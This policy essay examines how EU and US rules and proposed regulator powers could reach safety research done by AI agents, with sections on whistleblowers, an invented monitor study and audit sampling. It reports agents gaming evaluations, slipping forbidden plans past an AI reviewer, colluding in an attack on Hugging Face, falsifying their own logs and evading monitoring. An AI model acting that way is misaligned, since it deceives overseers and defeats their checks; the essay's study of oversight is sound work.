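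These rights depend on national laws and courts. A researcher in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool, but a European court probably couldn't do much for her if her employer fired her in California.

Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice, under which signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture, may help a little. One listed sign of such a culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. This wording isn't limited to breaches of the law or to staff in Europe. But it is an example in a voluntary code, so the researcher couldn't sue under it. The AI Office could consider the company's conduct when judging whether it had followed the Code.

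### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close several of the gaps in American law. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law on AI, security weaknesses that could let others steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety.

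The last of these fits the researcher's case well, because her managers knew about the error and did not correct it. She would still have to show that the error created a danger, but not that the danger threatened 50 people. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending in November.

Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft addressed whistleblowers, but a discussion draft gives employees no legal protection. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urged Congress to expand the current proposals and tailor them to the AI industry.

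### What happened to people who spoke up

Most of the known cases concern OpenAI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues say OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

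Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for reporting. Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs* reports that OpenAI said it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC responded to the complaint but had not announced any action at that time.

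The closest match to the researcher's case is also from 2024. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs* reports that insiders told the Washington Post that staff had rushed GPT-4 Omni's safety tests to meet a launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one said. Even if SB 53 had existed then, it would not have explicitly protected the insiders for telling a newspaper.

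In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees and their supporters wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit business, as the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* reports. That October, both officials allowed a revised plan with conditions on safety oversight. The letter may have influenced them, but they had already started looking into the plan. The letter also concerned who controls the company rather than any particular study.

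The 2026 cases are closer to safety research. According to a letter from 20 House Democrats, summarised in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time, according to the New York Times, which the letter cites.

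Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. OpenAI said all three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. The researchers deny leaking anything confidential.

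Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, a conversation with METR would not in itself be a protected disclosure, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. If one of the three had earlier made a protected report to a manager, and could show that the report contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired that person anyway. Wang warned that colleagues would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. If she is right, the firings may also weaken outside reviews, because reviewers depend on staff who are willing to talk to them.

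The firings prompted House Democrats to ask OpenAI what the three had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They could not compel an answer while in the minority, but they will control the House from January. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, among other things. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning from current and former staff, but its claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. The investigation began with the attack, which OpenAI says it learned about from Hugging Face,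 so the most serious official action so far apparently started with a victim rather than an employee. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, and an employee who could identify the missing records would be very useful to it.

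### Flaws that nobody is placed to report

An employee can reveal things that an auditor would probably miss. If a company withheld an awkward message from an Illinois auditor, the auditor might never know. The researcher was there when her managers admitted the error. She can also explain why the score matters, which may be hard to work out from the files.

But whistleblower laws protect reports of wrongdoing or danger, and many flawed studies involve neither. An employee who noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no could have raised it through the internal channel in good faith. Going to the Attorney General would have been a real risk, because the mistake pointed to no evident danger and may not have been material. An outside reviewer with access to the responses could simply have recorded the mistake, as METR did.

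AI-produced research would make this route less reliable, because fewer people would see each study closely enough to notice a flaw. When people do the work, one may write the scoring program, another run it and a third analyse the results, so all three have a chance to catch the error. If AI agents do all of this and one manager reads the final report, perhaps nobody at the company knows that the score is wrong. An agent might record the problem in its logs, but the laws protect people who report, so somebody would first have to read the logs.

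A colleague who had seen only the agents' summary would also have trouble showing reasonable cause for her suspicions. If she reported them anonymously, the company could more easily guess who she was, because few people had worked on the study. And managers who never learned of the error could more plausibly claim they published the score in good faith, which would weaken the researcher's best ground for reporting it.

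## If AI agents did the research, which of these rules would reach it?

Most of these rules would reach research by AI agents only when the company released the model it studied. Before then, a US state agency might get a short summary. The European Commission might demand the records, but the company could dispute its authority to do so. None of the rules depends on who did the research or requires a company to state which of its results AI produced.

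### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, it reached at least AL3, where it does large parts of a task under close direction. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

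Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

The 26% covers AI research in general, not just safety research. By Anthropic's figures for one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all its AI research, but about 12% of the power for AI-driven research. If those figures are comparable, safety research relied on AI roughly twice as heavily as the company's research as a whole, measured by computing power.

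People see very little of this work directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached people. The system screens for threatening behaviour, so a transcript of careless but harmless research would probably never reach anyone.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI wants an AI researcher that can advance work on alignment, among other things, by March 2028, according to The Indian Express'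 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How good the research is

Agents seem to do well when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on public benchmarks. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

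For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues say as much, and don't treat it as a direct comparison. (Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model did the research.)

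They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and the agents were copies of it, so the 39 include only cheating that the model recognised.

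Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credit for each question. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

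The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was weak. They dropped promising ideas after small tests, and when a few signals failed, one agent concluded that no useful signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A partial repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

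The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. Still, a safety study often resembles Kirgis's open-ended questions more than Chen's benchmarks, because somebody has to decide what evidence would show that a model is safe.

### An invented example

Suppose a large frontier developer in California has signed both the EU Code and the White House accord. It has trained a new model and wants its staff to use it widely before any release. The company needs a monitor, a program that watches the model and raises an alarm if the model behaves deceptively. AI agents run 4,000 experiments on the monitor, report 12 of them, and write a paper concluding that it works. One employee reads and signs the paper, and the company cites it to justify the internal use.

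The paper could be sound, since most of the other 3,988 experiments might be failed set-ups or trials of earlier versions, which any researcher would leave out. But if the monitor is no better than the one it replaces, and each experiment has a 1% chance of making it look better by luck, about 40 of the 4,000 experiments would look like successes, more than three times the 12 reported. A reader who sees only those 12 results can't tell which of these happened.

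While only the company's staff use the model, the rules apply as follows:

| Rule | Does it cover the study? | When? | Would anyone outside see more than the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear, because the Act may not apply to the model | Once the company uses the model in the EU, on the Commission's broader reading | Possibly, if the Commission has authority and asks |
| EU Code of Practice | Only in general terms, through the company's framework | Within five business days of the company approving the framework | No; the AI Office sees the framework, not the study |
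| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, through a summary of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No; the state sees the summary |
| Illinois Act | Indirectly, through a similar summary and, from 2028, an audit | Same schedule for the summary; yearly for the audit | Perhaps the auditor |
| White House accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary pledge | When the company chooses | Only if the company agrees |

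The EU Act's exclusion for research before release, and the dispute over purely internal models, make the first row uncertain. Samwald and colleagues wrote the Code to cover models that a company is developing or using as well as those it sells, but until a model goes on the market, the company has to run only lighter tests, not the full risk assessment. The company must also reassess its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to think that a change in how it develops models will make the framework inadequate. Handing safety research to agents might be such a change, though the company would judge that for itself.

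The state laws fit the example's subject well. From January 2028, Illinois law requires a framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent "oversight mechanisms", which include monitors. California's wording is similar. But the developer could write a one-sentence summary stating that it tested the monitor and found it effective. An Illinois auditor could ask for the 4,000 records to check that sentence, but would have to argue that they were "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit.

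A bad monitor would also weaken the Illinois law's incident reporting rule. A developer must report certain incidents in which a model deceives it to escape control, and has 72 hours to do so after learning the facts. If the monitor misses the deception, the developer may never learn the facts, so the deadline may never start.

Of the five, the accord matches the example most closely because it calls for an outside auditor to assess a company's monitoring and detection, but it is the only one with no legal force.

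### The same model after release

Now suppose the company releases the model in the EU and the United States, and cites the same study in support.

| Rule | Does it cover the study? | When? | Would anyone outside see more than the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as evidence of how the company assessed and reduced the risks | From release, when the Commission asks | Yes, if the Commission demands the records |
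| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later for the full report | Probably the AI Office, which gets samples and can ask for more |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it forms part of the assessment of catastrophic risk | At release | No; the public sees a summary |
| Illinois Act | Same as California, plus the audit from 2028 | At release, then yearly | Perhaps the auditor |
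| White House accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary pledge | When the company chooses | Only if the company agrees |

The EU rows improve most. The Commission could use Article 91 to request the data and logs from all 4,000 experiments. But it would have to suspect that they existed, and a paper that describes 12 of them might give no hint of the rest.

Under the Code, the AI Office receives at least five random samples from each relevant model evaluation. The company would have to provide a minimum of 20,000 samples if it counted each experiment as a separate evaluation, but only five if it counted the whole project as one. It could also argue that the agents had tested a safeguard rather than the model, in which case it would have to describe the monitor but provide no samples. The rule is meant to let the AI Office interpret the results independently, which supports a broader reading,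 but the company would be the first to decide how the rule applies.

In the United States, when a developer releases a model, the main added duty is to publish a summary. Illinois requires large developers to publish theirs in a machine-readable format to help others verify their claims. This format makes the summaries easier to compare but doesn't add any evidence to them.

### What the Code requires about the use of AI

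Three parts of the Code's Model Report deal with AI's role in research, although their drafters did not write them as rules on authorship.

Measure 7.1(2) covers how a company has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. In the example, this would oblige the company to tell the AI Office that agents had evaluated the monitor. But the company would put this in the report on the model that did the research. If the agents ran on an older model, an official reading the new model's report might not connect the two. The company could also comply with a general sentence about using the older model in safety research, without linking it to any particular study.

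Under Measure 7.3(4), the company gives a high-level description of how it plans to develop the model further, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office would learn from this that agents were about to take over more of the work, which could prompt it to ask for records in time. The description would not show which existing results came from agents.

Measure 7.5 concerns changes that affect whether safeguards still work, such as a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) becoming harder for people to read. If the company's monitor relied on that reasoning, this change could undermine the study's conclusion. It would also make the agents' own work harder to check. Chen and colleagues found some of the agents' cheating by searching their reasoning, where one agent called resubmitting the same model "just a lottery". If that reasoning were illegible, a reviewer might see only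 that the agent had run the test again.

All three measures operate through the Model Report, so they give the AI Office nothing while the model stays inside the company.

### Where the rules fall short

The timing matters because companies already use AI agents for research, as the imaginary company does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Much of the work involved models that Anthropic had not released.

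Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure should be treated with caution because METR itself noted in May that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. But even if the effect were much smaller, an unreleased model could shape its successor before becoming subject to the rules tied to release.

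The same investigation showed that summaries are a poor substitute for records. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who had only the public report would have struggled to reach that view.

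METR could do this because Anthropic chose to give it access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

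According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to host should get access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Evaluators with that access could probably open all 4,000 records in the example, but no rule in either table entitles them to that access.

Finally, a company can omit AI's role when it reports its results. The state laws require large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but not how far AI agents did. Kirgis and colleagues give an example from ordinary model development. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card, OpenAI's published safety document, did not mention this. Under Measure 7.1(2), OpenAI should have described such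 use to the AI Office, but that report is not public.

### Should it matter who did the research?

A developer could object that the law should judge a safety claim by its evidence, whoever produced it. People also run many tests and report the best ones, and people miscounted the missing answer in Anthropic's survey. Readers would learn little from an "AI-assisted" label at a company where AI takes part in more than 90% of the work, and the label might prejudice them against good research. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the data went against them, and they supplied code to reproduce every result.

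This objection is right about the standard of proof. Whether a monitor works doesn't depend on who tested it, so a regulator should not accept weaker evidence from a person than from an agent. But a reviewer needs to know who did the work to decide what to check. Few readers would suspect that 12 results came from 4,000 attempts if they thought a small team had run the experiments by hand. They might also take agreement between ten agents as confirmation, when ten copies of one model can share the same blind spot. And if the agents run on the model that the monitor is supposed to watch, that model has in effect helped test its own monitor.

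Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this can go wrong even if agents don't cheat. Many tasks in alignment research are hard for people to supervise, so agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. The company would then be confident in an unsafe model. The employee who signed the paper would sincerely believe it, so a state could use its ban on false statements only by showing that it was unreasonable to rely on one signature. Studies like the one by Kirgis and colleagues would help the state show this.

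Researchers who work with agents already treat the agents' output differently from human work. Chen and colleagues hid one set of test data from the agents, finalized each paper's text before any results came in, and checked every program against its description. They could choose those precautions because they knew agents were doing the work. Ziosi and colleagues include fully automated AI research among the problems California has yet to address. A duty to disclose the agents' role would not change the standard of proof, but an official would know which studies to ask about.

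## What powers would a regulator need to examine research done by AI agents?

A regulator would need the power to find out which studies exist, preserve their records and choose its own sample to examine. It would also need to be able to question the people responsible, rerun key experiments, query the model that did the work and appoint outside experts. During the examination, it would need to be able to stop the company from relying on the result, and to punish it for deleting records or giving false answers. The European Commission has several of these powers over models on the EU market, while American state officials have very few. The biggest gap is in finding studies and preserving their records, because neither the EU nor California, New York or Illinois requires developers to list their AI-produced studies or keep their research agents' logs.

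### What investigators managed at OpenAI

The closest precedent for examining research done by AI agents is the outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concerned an incident rather than a study, but a reviewer of AI-produced research would also have to work through long records of what agents read, reasoned and did.

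OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript covered one agent's run, and many contained millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

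The investigators had this access only because OpenAI agreed to it. The company set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on seven questions with the investigators, and could redact any non-public information from their report. OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in total, and METR says the later visits led it to revise the report significantly. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

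By agreement, they did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also could not query the main model involved or rule out that agents had altered some of the records. The Decoder reports that METR has called for fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

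METR also admits that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back.

### The powers and the nearest existing rules

| Power | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
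| Learn that the study exists | Model Reports under the EU Code; state summaries of internal-use risks | A list of studies, with the number of runs behind each |
| Preserve its records | The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems | The same for research agents, including unreported runs |
| Choose the sample | Document requests under Article 91 of the AI Act | A right to draw at random from a complete list |
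| Question the people responsible | Inspections of AI systems under Article 75a | Any equivalent for models |
| Rerun key experiments | Model evaluations under Article 92 | A clear duty to supply the original set-up and the computing power |
| Query the model that did the work | Article 92, if that model is on the EU market | A duty to keep old versions, and clear access to internal models |
| Appoint outside experts | Article 92 | An equivalent in the American states |
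| Stop reliance on the result | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93 | A narrower order that sets one study aside, even during internal use |
| Punish deletion or false answers | Fines under Article 101 | A penalty for deleting records before anyone asks for them |

The FRONTIER Act would fill some of these gaps in the United States, for instance on interviews with staff, if Congress passed it.

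### Finding the study

An official can't request a study they don't know exists, and the simplest remedy would be a register of AI-produced studies that bear on a decision to train, use or release a model. Each entry would list the question, the models that did the work, the number of runs and the name of the person who signed the result. The number of runs may be the most useful item. In the invented example of the monitor, it would have shown that 12 reported results came from 4,000 experiments. Limiting the register to studies that bear on such a decision is important because a register of everything agents do would be far too long to use.

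Developers are starting to write safety cases, which could serve as part of such a register. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A good safety case names the evidence for each step of the argument, so a regulator who had one would know which studies to ask for.

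OpenAI's guidelines on training models safely, published in September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not the model's later use inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

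A law could require the developer to send the regulator its safety case at each of those points, so that officials would learn about a study before staff began to rely on the model. But a company writes a safety case to support a conclusion, and may leave out a study that found evidence against it. The register would therefore have to include unfavourable studies on the same question.

Some people in the industry want governments to know more about this work. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes a September 2026 paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper warns that AI may soon automate AI research and calls on the government to find out quickly what is happening.

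### Keeping the records

An AI agent's log has to contain much more than a human researcher's notes, because a reviewer can often ask the researcher to fill gaps but may have nobody to ask about an agent's run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that logs include the instructions given to the model, the outside information it received, its reasoning and planned actions, and what it did. Other software around the model, such as filters, should have its own log so that investigators can tell which part caused a fault. The paper also suggests keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, even if nothing has gone wrong.

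*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows the kind of records an AI agent can keep of its research. Its agent saved its plans before running the experiments that used them, marked each claim as exploratory or not, and recorded every request to a language model along with the response and the cost. A single script could regenerate the reported numbers, tables and figures without using AI. The saved plans are particularly useful to a reviewer because they show whether the agent predicted a result or went looking for one afterwards. The project's local computing all ran on one laptop, so keeping such records need not be expensive, at least on a small scale.

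Existing law requires similar records, but for other systems. Recital 71 of the AI Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, calls for records of how developers built, trained and tested high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, as *Right to History* (2026) notes. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the logging rule does not necessarily cover a tool that a company uses to develop another product. A research agent is usually that kind of tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that logs are especially critical for agents, because an auditor has to reconstruct a long chain of decisions and actions rather than a single output.

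Six months would also be too short a time to keep records, because a company may rely on a study for as long as it uses the model, and a fault may come to light only after an incident. Illinois requires unredacted audit reports to be kept for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The same period would suit the records of a study that supported the model's release.

Records are useful only if agents can't change them. METR estimated that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases it found were small tests and mostly easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action. In a separate pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood found that agents could have kept hundreds of their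 actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage, which accepts new records but prevents anyone from editing old ones. A law could also require a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer sent the regulator this fingerprint on the day of the run, officials could check years later that they had the original log. Sending it would not expose trade secrets, because the fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents. It also would not reveal whether an agent had falsified the log while writing it.

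### How many runs must someone read?

At this scale people can't read everything closely, so the regulator has to take a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of a study's runs is flawed. One run drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed run, the reviewer has to draw enough runs to bring that probability down to 5%:

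*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of the runs are flawed, the reviewer needs to sample 299. If the reviewer recognises only half of the flaws, the detectable share falls to 0.5% and the required sample doubles to 598. The table gives the expert time needed, assuming that each run takes two hours to check and a reviewer works 1,700 hours a year.

| Share of runs with a flaw | Flaws the reviewer recognises | Runs to draw | Expert hours | Working years |
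|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | 598 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Half | 598 | 1,196 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | 5,990 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 | 11,980 | 7.0 |

The formula assumes the study has many more runs than the sample. For a study of 4,000 runs, a sample of 288 would be enough at 1% and 2,108 at 0.1%.

Two hours is optimistic for the longest runs. A transcript of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 299 of them in full would take one person almost nine years of full-time work. A reviewer would have to read only the most important parts, and would recognise fewer flaws as a result.

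The calculation works only if the sample is random. If the company chooses the runs, it can pick 299 sound ones however many flawed ones there are. It can mislead the regulator without being dishonest, because staff asked for good examples will naturally pick runs that finished properly and are easy to follow, and these are probably less likely to contain a fault. The regulator also needs a complete list of runs to sample from, since it can't draw a run that the company left off the list.

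In METR's investigation, OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These helped the investigators reconstruct the attack but could not show what the other agents had been doing. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the dataset, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 0.6% chance of including none of them.

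Random sampling works best for finding occasional faults, such as cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in about 2.4% of their research agents' runs, and at that rate a random sample of 122 runs would be enough to detect it. A broken scoring program spoils every run, so a reviewer could find it by examining one run closely. Selective reporting may not show up in any single run, because each run can be sound even if the company reports only the lucky ones. To detect it, the regulator needs the outcome of every run, which a simple program can count. Besides the random sample, the regulator should read every run that the paper cites.

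One flawed run gives the regulator a reason to look further, and perhaps to draw a second sample to estimate how common the fault is, but it does not prove that the conclusion is wrong.

### Letting AI read the rest

AI can read all the records, which would help most in finding rare faults. METR's investigators relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and say that without AI they could not have done the work in the time they had. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

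Those pages contained errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. A search for falsified records found 96 cases but missed several others, so it is realistic to assume for AI as well that a reviewer recognises only some of the flaws.

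The more worrying errors favoured the agents under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When the investigators had a second agent review the matter, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, though METR found no specific instance.

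Repeating a review also helps less when the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose one AI reviewer catches half of the flaws. A second reviewer that also catches half, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would raise the total to 75%. If the second reviewer misses the same flaws as the first, the total stays at 50%, and the regulator may become more confident without good reason. Using a different developer's model should reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses.

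The safest arrangement is probably for AI to read every run and for people to check a random sample of those it passes. The regulator could also insert records with known faults to measure how many the AI catches. If the AI passed 4,000 runs and people found no faults in a random sample of 299, the regulator could be fairly confident that less than 1% of the 4,000 contained a fault that people can recognise, but it would still know little about faults that people also miss.

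### Questioning people and rerunning the work

An official would want to ask the people who set the agents' task and signed the result what they did in between, including whether the signatory opened any of the logs and who decided which results to report. At OpenAI, interviews helped METR understand how the company had put its datasets together, which was not clear from the files alone. The terms of voluntary reviews, such as Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, can restrict the use of such evidence. A statute could let the regulator use employees' statements without the company's approval.

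The log should show the regulator whom to question. *Agentic process evidence* cites a 2026 standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, that requires logs of critical actions to identify who approved them and when.

Next, the regulator would check that the reported figures follow from the stored data, which might take an afternoon if the developer has kept a script like the one in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. To find out whether the data themselves are reliable, the regulator has to rerun experiments. It would choose the few whose failure to replicate would change the conclusion, and repeat each several times because a model's output varies from run to run.

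Reruns would usually have to take place on the developer's systems, since the models are secret and too large for most outside computers. The developer must also supply enough computing capacity. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. A regulator held to the original limit would have needed far longer.

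Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to a model after the company has replaced it, because otherwise nobody outside the company can replicate earlier tests. METR could not query the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI had a good safety reason for this, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. A law could require the developer to preserve such a model and let the regulator run it in an isolated system.

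An official would learn more about a model's mistake by giving the model the same task 50 times and counting how often the mistake recurs than by just asking the model why it made the mistake, since its explanation may be untrue.

### Experts, pauses and penalties

Few officials will be able to judge every study themselves, so the regulator must be able to appoint outside experts and decide what they may publish. In a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Experts appointed by a regulator could give officials the full report even if the public version was short.

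A regulator could bar a company from relying on a disputed study, which would be milder than making it withdraw a model. The company could keep studying the model, but could not use the disputed result to justify a release or wider internal use until the examination ended. OpenAI already has a similar internal rule. If its monitoring raises a serious security alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

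Such an order could do damage if the study turned out to be sound, because a delay of a few months is expensive in this industry. The regulator should therefore have to give reasons and meet a deadline. The company should be able to appeal to a judge and to support its decision with other evidence.

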